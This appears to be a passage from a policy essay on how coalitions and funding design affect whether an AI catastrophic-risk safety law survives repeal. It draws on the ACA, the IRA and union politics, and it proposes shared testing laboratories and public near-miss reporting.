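A retraining fund attached to the safety rule would bring in new defenders, including the unions and colleges that ran the courses, but the two laws suggest that they would defend the fund rather than the rule. A future Congress that disliked the rule could repeal it and keep the fund, and most trainees would never hear about the repeal. A course is also a one-off benefit, like the credit for an electric car, so people who had already taken one would lose nothing if Congress closed the fund to newcomers.

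A partner that benefited from a law may still oppose the law's purpose. According to Meyer, the Biden administration did more for the United Auto Workers than any administration had in a long time, yet the union later welcomed the repeal of emissions policies. Meyer's explanation is that car companies earn more from large petrol vehicles and share profits with their workers. Gazmararian replies that the union represents people with conflicting interests, including some who make engine parts that electric cars do not need. Unions that partner with an AI safety group will have similar divisions, since some members will lose work to AI and others will build data centers.

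The fund might well disappear before the rule does. Congress can change taxes and spending through a budget procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It used reconciliation to end the ACA's penalty in 2017 and to cut the IRA's credits in 2025. Repealing a rule that only regulates companies would usually take 60 votes, because reconciliation is for measures that affect the budget. Adding a large fund therefore gives opponents a part of the law that they can repeal with fewer votes. If they did, the safety rule would remain in force but would lose the partners who joined because of the fund.

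Drafters could try to make the parts harder to separate by funding the retraining with a charge on AI developers, so that repealing the charge would take money from trainees. This link is weak in Washington, as the ACA's taxes show, because Congress can borrow to replace the revenue. It should hold better in the states, most of which have to balance their budgets.

A shared institution would probably be a stronger link than shared money. If the same laboratory tested chatbots for encouraging self-harm and models for helping to make weapons, parents' groups as well as safety groups would object to closing it. This follows Patashnik's advice to change institutions, and it would give some of the public a visible reason to value the laboratory. Legislators could still keep the laboratory but end its weapons testing, so safety groups would need parents who understood why that testing mattered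 and were willing to say so.

Bergquist draws a related lesson from the battery plants. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies*, Bergquist advises explaining the link between a law and its benefits from the start, and helping the people who gain from it organise. For a catastrophic-risk rule, that would mean publishing an account of each near miss the rule caught, with dangerous details removed, and naming the duty that brought it to light. Anonymised yearly totals can't show which duty exposed a particular near miss.
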